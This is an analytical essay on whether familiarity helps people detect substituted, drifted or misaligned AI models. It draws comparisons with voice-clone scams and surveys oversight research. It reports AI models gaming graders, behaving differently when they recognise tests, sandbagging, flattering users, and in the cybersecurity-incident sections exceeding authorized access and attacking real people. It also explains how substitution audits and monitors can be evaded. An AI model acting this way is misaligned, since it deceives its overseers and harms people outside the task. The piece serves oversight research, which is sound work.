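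A user who didn't know where the old model failed, and accepted everything, would have gone from 20 errors to ten. So the update hurts only the user who knew the old model well. This is the clearest case in which familiarity itself causes the harm, and it happens without anyone deceiving the user. The researchers propose that developers train updates to avoid new kinds of error, which usually means giving up some accuracy.

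### Automated overseers

Software doesn't get bored, and it may be better than people at judging who wrote something. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) tested how well people and models could tell human answers from AI-generated ones. Measured by d-prime, GPT-4 did worse than the human judges, but GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 also showed almost no response bias on one of the two tasks.

Software that looks for a substitute can still miss one that takes over mid-conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested classifiers that had learned the expected model's style and flagged replies that looked unusual for it. They wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the expected model's own replies. The table shows the share of substitute replies they caught when the expected model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

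| Substitute | It wrote the whole conversation | It took over from Sonnet | It took over, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| MiniMax | 97% | 55% | 55% |

A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, so a substitute that receives Sonnet's earlier replies starts to write more like Sonnet. At a false-alarm rate of 8%, the drop in detection for Haiku means that d-prime fell from about 2.5 to 1.5. A provider cutting costs would also be most likely to substitute Haiku, because it is a smaller model from the same company. Retraining the classifiers on conversations with a hand-over helped somewhat with Haiku and DeepSeek, but not with MiniMax, which was not in their training data.

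The effect depends on the expected model. When that was a model called Sol, the better classifier still caught 92% to 94% of substitutes after a hand-over, only a few percentage points lower than before. Where the loss is large, it resembles the change deafness of people on the phone but has a different cause. Fenn's listeners weren't paying attention to the voice, whereas the classifiers examine every reply, and the substitute's replies are in fact more like those of the model it replaced.

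Models rarely report that someone has tampered with their writing. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested 19 models, with 10,100 trials each, by swapping a word in the model's output mid-answer and letting it continue, without asking it to look for tampering. No model reported a switched word in more than 1.3% of its replies, and the overall rate was below 0.1%. Yet in all 19, the swap made the model less certain about the words that followed and led it to assign those words lower probability, so the change had registered internally. Some replies did mention a problem but attributed it to a typo, a deliberate joke or a mistake in the user's question, much as a person who hears an impersonator on the phone might blame a cold or a bad line.

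Greater capability doesn't reliably fix such misses. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) had models judge whether texts served a hidden intention. When the models weren't told what kind of intention to look for, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more real cases, and its overall score was slightly lower. This looks more like a greater tendency to answer "nothing wrong" than an improved ability to detect hidden intentions.

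An overseer that closely resembles the model it checks may also accept that model's mistakes as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the errors of many models and had some of them, including Google's Gemma 2, grade the others' answers. The grading models gave higher scores to models whose errors were similar to their own, and more capable models made more similar errors.

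This matters most when a company adds a second automated overseer to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10% of bad outputs. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 10% will still get through, and the overseers' agreement will make the result look well checked. Russell's five readers did better together than individually because one looked at vocabulary, another at quotations and another at how the article flowed, whereas five copies of the best reader would all have made the same mistakes.

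## The argument from scams to AI oversight, premise by premise

The comparison between scam victims and AI overseers amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. People who know someone well often accept an imitation when they are not looking for one.
2. They accept it because it matches what they expect, and a match does not show where something came from.
3. Overseers who know a model also judge it largely by whether its outputs match what they expect.
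4. A substituted, altered or misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) can match on everything they see.

The conclusion is that familiarity protects overseers little and may even make them less careful.

The argument has a gap even if every premise is true. Premise 4 is about what a model *can* do, while the conclusion is about how much protection overseers have in practice. Most front-door locks can be picked, but they still keep most burglars out. The argument therefore needs a rough estimate of how often a changed model matches.

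The conclusion also depends more on the premises about overseers than on the premises about people. If overseers judged by a match, and a bad model matched, they would be vulnerable even if no parent had ever paid a scammer. The scams add evidence that people rely on a match even when a great deal is at stake.

### Few tests with close relatives

The evidence for premise 1 is weakest for the people who know each other best. There seems to be no published test of whether relatives can pick out clones of each other's voices, and the staged scam calls involved only seven pairs. So "often" is a guess for mothers and daughters, and the true rate could be one call in three or one in 50.

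This matters less for oversight than for scams, because few overseers know a model as well as a mother knows her daughter. A tester may spend weeks with a new model, and a programmer may spend months with an agent. That is more like knowing a colleague or a radio presenter. The tests with celebrity voices found that familiarity gave no reliable protection, even to listeners who were looking for fakes.

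But findings about voices may not apply to text. The five expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study spotted machine-written articles far more reliably than any group of listeners has spotted good voice clones. Their success doesn't refute the premise, because they were looking for machine writing. But it does suggest a narrower premise, that knowing someone well doesn't reliably stop people from accepting an imitation when nothing has made them suspicious. That is a good reason not to use familiarity as the only check, but it doesn't show that familiarity is of little use.

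### Panic and time to think

Panic might explain why the scams worked even if familiarity played no part. Del Mastro believed that a man was holding her daughter, whereas an overseer who reads a model's answers at a desk can go back to them later. If fear and haste caused most of the losses, the scams would be weak evidence about people who are neither afraid nor rushed.

Pressure isn't necessary, though. The students who gave their ID numbers to a cloned voice faced no emergency.

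Overseers can also be in a hurry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found the fourth case in it.

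Extra reading time helps only if there is something to find. Suppose a substitute model leaves a sign in one answer out of ten, and a hurried reader spots a fifth of the signs (both figures are invented). After 50 answers, the hurried reader has a 64% chance of having spotted at least one, while a careful reader who misses nothing has a 99.5% chance. If the answers contain no signs, which is the situation Premise 2 describes, neither reader has any chance of spotting one.

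### Logs, measurements and rare faults

The main objection to premise 3 is that unhurried overseers can also collect other kinds of evidence, which don't require a person with a feel for the model. A mother on the phone may hear ten seconds of sobbing, while an overseer may have logs of everything an agent did, can run the same task a hundred times, and can compare scores from before and after an update. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

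Premise 3 is therefore overstated as a description of professional overseers. It better fits everyday users and staff who approve an agent's work as it comes in. Even for professional overseers, though, logs help only if someone examines the right part of them, and there are usually far more sessions than anyone can read.

Suppose that a fault shows in a fraction *p* of sessions, where a session is one conversation or task, and that an overseer reads *n* sessions chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the fault is

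1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in one session in 10,000, someone who reads 500 sessions has about a 5% chance of seeing it. They would have to read about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance.

| The fault shows in | Chance that 500 sessions include it | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 100 | 99% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 3,000,000 |

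An overseer who has read 500 sessions without finding a fault can be 95% confident only that the fault appears in fewer than about one session in 170. That would be a poor guarantee for a widely used model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. A fault that appeared in one query in 10,000 would appear about 100,000 times in every billion queries.

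Knowing the model well barely changes these odds if the overseer reads at random. An overseer who recognizes every instance of the one-in-10,000 fault has a 4.9% chance of catching it in 500 sessions, compared with 2.5% for one who recognizes only half of them. Experience helps much more if the overseer has learned where to look, though only until an update moves the faults. If the fault occurs only in one kind of task that makes up 1% of sessions, an overseer who reads only those sessions needs about 300 of them instead of 30,000.

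Software can read far more than people can. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The original set of 141,000 transcripts contained three incidents, or about one in 47,000, so a person reading 500 at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing one.

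This addresses the problem of volume well, but it addresses the problem of expectation less well, because the company chose what to scan for after it knew what had gone wrong. A clean result from a search for internet access provides little evidence about unrelated faults.

Overseers can also estimate how common a fault is before they have seen it happen. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a model will show the unwanted behavior in response to each test query. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones grow predictably as the number of queries rises, so the researchers can extend the trend to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests came within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that the test queries resemble those people will send later.

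A related approach is to generate examples of the rare behavior directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic transcripts in which a model shows a chosen behavior. No earlier training method did better than a simple baseline of drawing ordinary transcripts until enough show the behavior, then training the model on those. Each example of a one-in-10,000 fault would take about 10,000 draws.

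Both methods make rare faults much easier to study than random reading does, but someone has to name the behavior first. The overseer's expectations about what might go wrong therefore still determine what gets measured, though they matter less than premise 3 implies.

### Training on people's approval

One objection to premise 4 is that most models aren't designed to imitate anything. A voice clone sounds like the daughter because somebody built it to. A reseller who substitutes a cheaper model usually gets whatever that model writes, and a software fault is unintentional. If nothing pushes the outputs toward what the overseer expects, a reader who knows the original model should still be able to find differences.

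This objection seems right for software faults, but it can be partly answered for trained models, because developers often train them on people's approval. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that score well. If people prefer answers that look right to them, this training pushes outputs toward what people expect, even though the model isn't imitating anyone.

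Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect for prompts in which the user has made a mistake. In an idealized version of the training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr)

where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer trains toward reward. Suppose that a model at first agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one (invented figures). With β = 1, the agreeing answers gain a factor of about 2.7 and the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If the correcting answers score one point more instead, training with β = 1 reduces agreement to 8%.

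The result therefore depends on which answers the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So training on approval often makes a model more accurate, and makes it less accurate mainly where inaccurate answers get more approval.

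They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the prompt's mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings from that same person. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's pre-launch test with users relied partly on the same ratings, and a model trained to earn that approval will tend to pass a test that measures it.

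Training on approval isn't the only source of agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from before any such training to the released versions. All the versions without it already leaned toward an answer that the prompt suggested, and leaned further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These versions largely did not drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. An overseer who reveals the expected answer in a prompt may therefore get it from almost any model, while an overseer who argues with a model is more likely to get it to give in if it has had this later training.

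All this supports a weaker claim than premise 4. Training pushes a model toward what its raters approve of, which may differ from what an overseer wants. Training can also push too far, as it seems to have done with the GPT-4o update, which felt wrong to some of OpenAI's testers.

### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

A model can also match expectations because its goal is approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Such a model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward, and does that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims. The researchers compare it to a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them.

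To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that changed what each believed. One read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cared about the promise for its own sake should have acted much the same whichever documents it had read.

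The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results show that training can produce a model whose good behavior depends on what it thinks will earn a reward. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the figures don't describe a model that anyone could use.

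Reading more of such a model's ordinary outputs would not reveal this. If a fault shows in one session in 10,000, then 30,000 clean sessions are about 20 times as probable from a sound model as from a faulty one. Even 500 clean sessions are about 1.05 times as probable, which is slight evidence that the model is sound. But if the ordinary outputs are equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio stays at exactly 1, and an overseer who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely will still think so after reading a million sessions.

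Santos-Grueiro (2026) states this formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Two hypotheses about a model's aims are equivalent under a test if they give every possible set of results the same probability. Any finite test can only narrow the possibilities to a group of equivalent hypotheses, which may predict different behavior outside the test. If a model's behavior can depend on signs that it is being tested, that group can include both the hypothesis that it always complies and the hypothesis that it complies only in tests. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply only in tests, to show that such models can exist. He also stresses that behavioral tests are still informative, since they can find faults and set limits on how a model behaves under the tested conditions.

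The result is less alarming than it may sound, because all finite evidence has a similar limit. A bridge's 50-year record of carrying traffic is consistent with its collapsing next Tuesday, but nobody avoids the bridge for that reason. The level of concern should depend on whether the rival hypothesis was plausible to begin with. The o3 experiment makes reward-seeking more plausible, and it also shows that researchers can test for it by intervening on the model instead of just reading what it writes.

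### Models that recognize a test

The two hypotheses are especially hard to separate if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Overseers learn much of what they know about a model from tests, so they may know less about how it behaves elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, a recent model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

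Models also seem to represent the difference internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier to tell test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activity of six models. The classifier scored above 0.7 on all six, where guessing would score 0.5. This alone doesn't show that the models act on the difference, since the classifier might be detecting how people write test prompts.

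A model that recognizes a test also doesn't necessarily behave better in it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it might behave worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Merely telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, improving them if the description was right and worsening them if it was wrong.

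An informal experiment with a newer model had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

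Developers don't always know in which direction test awareness shifts their own models' results. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

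This uncertainty has already led overseers to disagree. During a security test by the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. The institute and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Models would behave well in tests they can recognize under either explanation, so more of those tests would not settle the disagreement.

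Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but that its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

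### Which of the four cases the argument covers

The argument works best for model substitution, particularly when a provider supplies a close relative of the expected model and the overseer judges it by reading its answers. The overseer is then relying on how well the answers match what they expect, and the match can be close. The argument is weaker when the substitute comes from an unrelated family, because its style is easier to tell apart. It hardly applies when the overseer compares the outputs with samples from the genuine model, because they aren't relying on familiarity.

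Familiarity helps people detect drift more than the argument implies. Nobody is imitating anything, and someone who knows how a model used to behave is well placed to notice that it has changed, as OpenAI's testers and Claude's users did in 2025. But the claim that familiarity makes people less careful applies better to drift, because people who have grown complacent about a reliable model may not check its updated version any more closely.

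Agent impersonation fits the argument badly, although it looks the most like a scam call. The attackers on the online marketplace copied only a trusted agent's name, so knowing how the real agent behaved could only have helped to spot them.

For hidden objectives, the conclusion can hold completely, but the scams aren't the reason, because the overseer is dealing with the right model and there is no imitation to detect. How much the overseer's experience helps depends on whether the objective ever affects the sessions people read.

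## Checks that do not depend on familiarity

A good check depends on something an imitator can't supply, however close the resemblance. A scammer's voice clone can match everything a mother remembers about how her daughter sounds, but the scammer still doesn't have the daughter's phone. In terms of likelihood ratios, a check is strong if the real source usually passes it and an impostor hardly ever does. Better cloning software helps impostors pass a check based on the sound of a voice, but it has no effect on who holds a phone or knows a secret.

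### Call-backs, code words and personal questions

The simplest check is to hang up and call the relative. The FTC advises using a number you know is right, and trying another relative or a friend if that fails, even if the caller has demanded secrecy. According to CyberSec24, the agency's November 2026 alert also tells families to pause and verify the story. Faking the daughter's number on an incoming call doesn't let a scammer answer when her mother dials it.

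A call to someone else can expose the fraud even if the person making it believes the story. AARP describes a father named Schildhorn who got a scam call saying his son had been in an accident. He believed it and phoned his daughter-in-law to ask her to tell his son's office. His son soon called him by video to say that he was fine and that the earlier call was a scam.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) explains that a separate channel is also useful to companies because an attacker would have to compromise both channels at once. However, the target has to choose the second channel. After the video meeting, the Arup employee received payment instructions by instant message from the same criminals who were behind the meeting.

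Callers try to prevent a call-back by keeping the target on the line, as Del Mastro's did, or by making it seem forbidden. In StaySafeOnline's example, a scammer says that a judge has imposed a gag order. A call-back can also fail because the relative doesn't answer. Suppose a daughter misses 40% of her mother's calls on ordinary days and would miss 95% if someone had kidnapped her (invented figures). An unanswered call is then about 2.4 times as likely if the kidnapping is real. That is weak evidence, but a frightened mother may take it as confirmation. In rarer cases, criminals take over the relative's phone number, so the call-back reaches them.

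A code word works without a second phone. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed, recommends one that only the two people know, and the participants in the seven staged scam calls suggested the same defense. CyberSec24 adds that the word shouldn't appear anywhere online. The FTC's advice page relies on call-backs and personal questions instead.

No published study seems to have tested whether people remember to ask for a code word during a frightening call, or whether a relative in real trouble can give it. There is some reason for doubt, though it comes from an expert's opinion and not a measurement. Roy, in *Signs a relative may be caught in a scam*, reports that Eva Velasquez, who heads the Identity Theft Resource Center, thinks urgency and secrecy raise people's adrenaline and lead them to make decisions they otherwise wouldn't.

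The table shows how much a forgotten word would matter if half of such calls were fake. The pass rates are invented.

| Check | Real relative passes | Scammer passes | Chance of a fake after a pass | Chance of a fake after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question whose answer is often online | 95% | 40% | 30% | 92% |
| Code word, relative calm | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Code word, relative panicking | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 67% |

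A correct code word is therefore almost as convincing from a panicking relative as from a calm one. But a missing word is much weaker evidence of a fake if the relative is panicking, so a parent who doesn't hear it should call back before deciding the emergency isn't real. A code word also does nothing if nobody asks for it, although a parent in Del Mastro's position could demand that the kidnapper get the word from her daughter.

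Some personal questions are much better checks than others. For people who don't feel able to hang up, the FTC suggests "What kind of dog do you have?" and "Where did you spend Thanksgiving last year?" An impersonator could find both answers in one holiday photograph on social media.

According to Bloomberg, someone posing as Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, messaged and then called another Ferrari executive in July 2024 about a confidential acquisition. The voice copied Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. When the executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

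Knowing Vigna helped the executive by providing both a reason for suspicion and a question to ask. But the caller failed because they didn't know what had been said in a recent private conversation, which no recording of Vigna's voice could supply. The same question would not have exposed an impersonator who had read the executive's messages, and it might have cast doubt on the real Vigna if he had forgotten the book.

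### Comparing samples of a model's output

Someone who buys access to a model can do the equivalent of calling back by comparing the service with a source they already trust. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to do this using only the text the service returns.

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, ideally similar to their own work. In the main experiments, these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
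2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from a trusted reference, such as a downloaded copy of the model, with the same settings.
3. Software compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which their text is identical. It averages these counts within each sample and between the two.
4. The software then calculates

discrepancy = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them

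If both samples come from the same model with the same settings, the discrepancy should be close to zero. Suppose that two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 12, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 9 (invented figures). The discrepancy is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain it, the software pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating this many times. If the random groups almost never produce a discrepancy of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the service and the reference differ.

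In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Compressing the weights or mishandling a setting also changes the answers, so the 11 services had not necessarily substituted another model. Some, however, were further from the genuine model than an entirely different model would have been.

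The test can also detect drift if the auditor uses the service's earlier answers as the reference. After Gao and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on 1,000 programming examples, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. An overseer can therefore learn that a model has changed without guessing where to look, but still has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

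A provider can defeat the test by substituting only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed version of the expected model, and the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider. This is because the discrepancy shrinks with the square of the share substituted. Replacing a fifth of the answers produces a twenty-fifth of the discrepancy that replacing all of them would produce, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it.

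Providers can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found that a customer who could see the probabilities the model assigned to each word had much stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

A newer test measures how often a model picks each option from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colors. A reader would learn nothing from any single answer, but models pick some options more often than others, and these patterns differ even within a model family. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five such questions 50 times each and compared the frequency of each option with its frequency in 1,000 stored answers per question from the genuine model. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. Someone who has used a model every day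 for a year probably doesn't know which number it picks most often, but the test doesn't require that knowledge.

For each of those four models, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the genuine model and 15 substitutes. False alarms barely affect that average, because the genuine model is only one of the 16 cases. By design, the test flags an honest service about 5% of the time, so a single alarm warrants a second audit before any accusation. A changed instruction or setting can also trigger an alarm when the model is genuine.

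A pass doesn't cover later requests either, because a reseller can switch models the next day, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the resellers they audited. A service could also use the right model but let it reason less than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) covers a separate audit for this.

### Proof of the weights in use

Comparing answers only shows whether two services behave alike. Cryptography can, in principle, tie each answer to a particular set of weights. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a short string computed from the weights. No one could feasibly find different weights that produce the same string. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that running the committed weights on the customer's prompt produces that answer. The customer's software can check the proof without seeing the weights.

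The difficulty is speed. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. *zkLLM* (2024) took under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is still far too slow for every message in a conversation.

Customers might not need a proof for every message. Suppose a customer picked 30 answers at random after receiving them, and the provider had to prove each one. If the provider had used a substitute for one answer in ten, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 came from the substitute. The customer would be in a much better position than someone comparing samples, because one failed proof is enough to detect the substitution.

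A faster method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that computes a short fingerprint of the software and weights loaded into it. The environment signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in, and the customer compares the fingerprint with the published value. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia chip with and without this protection. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced text 3% more slowly, and the wait for the first word rose by 16%.

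Providers have to agree to use such hardware, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Someone also has to publish the right fingerprint, which is easy for an open model but requires the developer's help for a closed one.

Neither the statistical tests nor the proofs reveal anything about a model's aims, so a model with a hidden objective would pass them all.

### Audits for hidden objectives

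Since ordinary outputs may never show a hidden objective, auditors need either more access to the model or ways to provoke unusual behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared what auditors could find with different kinds of access. The researchers gave a model the aim of exploiting flaws in reward models. They trained it on invented documents about these flaws, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and it learned to exploit them whether or not users wanted it to. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

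Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

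With only four teams, the results at best suggest that access helped. Even if access had made no difference, there would have been a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the one with the least access. The search was also easier than a real one might be, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents. The teams also had good reason to expect a hidden objective, and because they didn't investigate an unaltered model as well, the exercise couldn't show how often they would have reported an objective that didn't exist.

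Automated auditors have had less success with the same model. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that identified the objective in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another system combined the findings of many parallel investigations. If attempts were independent, ten would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones.

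In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an audit by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which is known as sandbagging. Another team tried to tell these models from ones that were doing their best, but couldn't do so reliably. Methods based on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models well. Training a model further on a single correct demonstration did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

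More access doesn't always help. The automated investigator in Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench* did best with tools that only send prompts and read answers, particularly when another model wrote a wide variety of prompts. Tools that examined a model's internal activity could be useful, but some tools that worked well on their own did not make the investigator more successful. This is in some tension with the result from the four teams. One possible explanation is that people could follow up a strange internal feature in ways that the software didn't. Another is that three of the human teams could search the training data.

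### Blind comparison, seeded faults and new reviewers

Overseers can also make ordinary review depend less on their expectations. In a blind comparison, reviewers judge outputs without knowing which version of a model wrote them. Some of the clearest evidence that such knowledge matters comes from fingerprint examiners. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but told them that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Three said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and only one repeated the original judgment.

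OpenAI could have used a blind comparison when its testers said that the sycophantic GPT-4o update felt slightly off. Sometimes giving them the old version under the same label would have shown how often they said this about a model that hadn't changed. If a tester can pick out the new version in 70% of pairs, about 47 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of showing that the tester isn't guessing. Blinding can't help if both versions have the same fault, or if it doesn't appear in any of the outputs.

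Seeded faults are known errors planted among the outputs a reviewer will check, to measure how many errors the reviewer misses. Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors and also finds six real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 75% of them, so there were probably about eight real errors and the reviewer missed two. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, so there could be between about seven and 12 real errors.

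McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors this way in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The experiment didn't test whether planting errors keeps reviewers alert over months of routine work.

Evidence on alertness comes from luggage screening. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that people missed far more weapons in simulated X-rays when weapons were rare. Short bursts of practice with many weapons and immediate feedback helped them find the rare ones afterward. Much of the benefit probably came from people becoming more willing to report a weapon, which also raises false alarms. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same practice works for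 people who review an AI agent's output. It would also prepare them mainly for faults that someone had thought to plant.

Reviewers new to a model haven't become complacent from seeing it behave well for a long time, and they have no outdated beliefs about where it fails. But they lack the experience that let Russell's expert readers recognize machine writing. No published study seems to have compared how well new and experienced reviewers detect a substituted or altered model. Such a study could show both groups the same outputs, some from a substitute, and give half of each group samples from the genuine model for comparison. In Kramer's experiment with faces, reference photographs helped even people who had never heard of the actor, so newcomers with genuine samples might do better than experienced reviewers without them.
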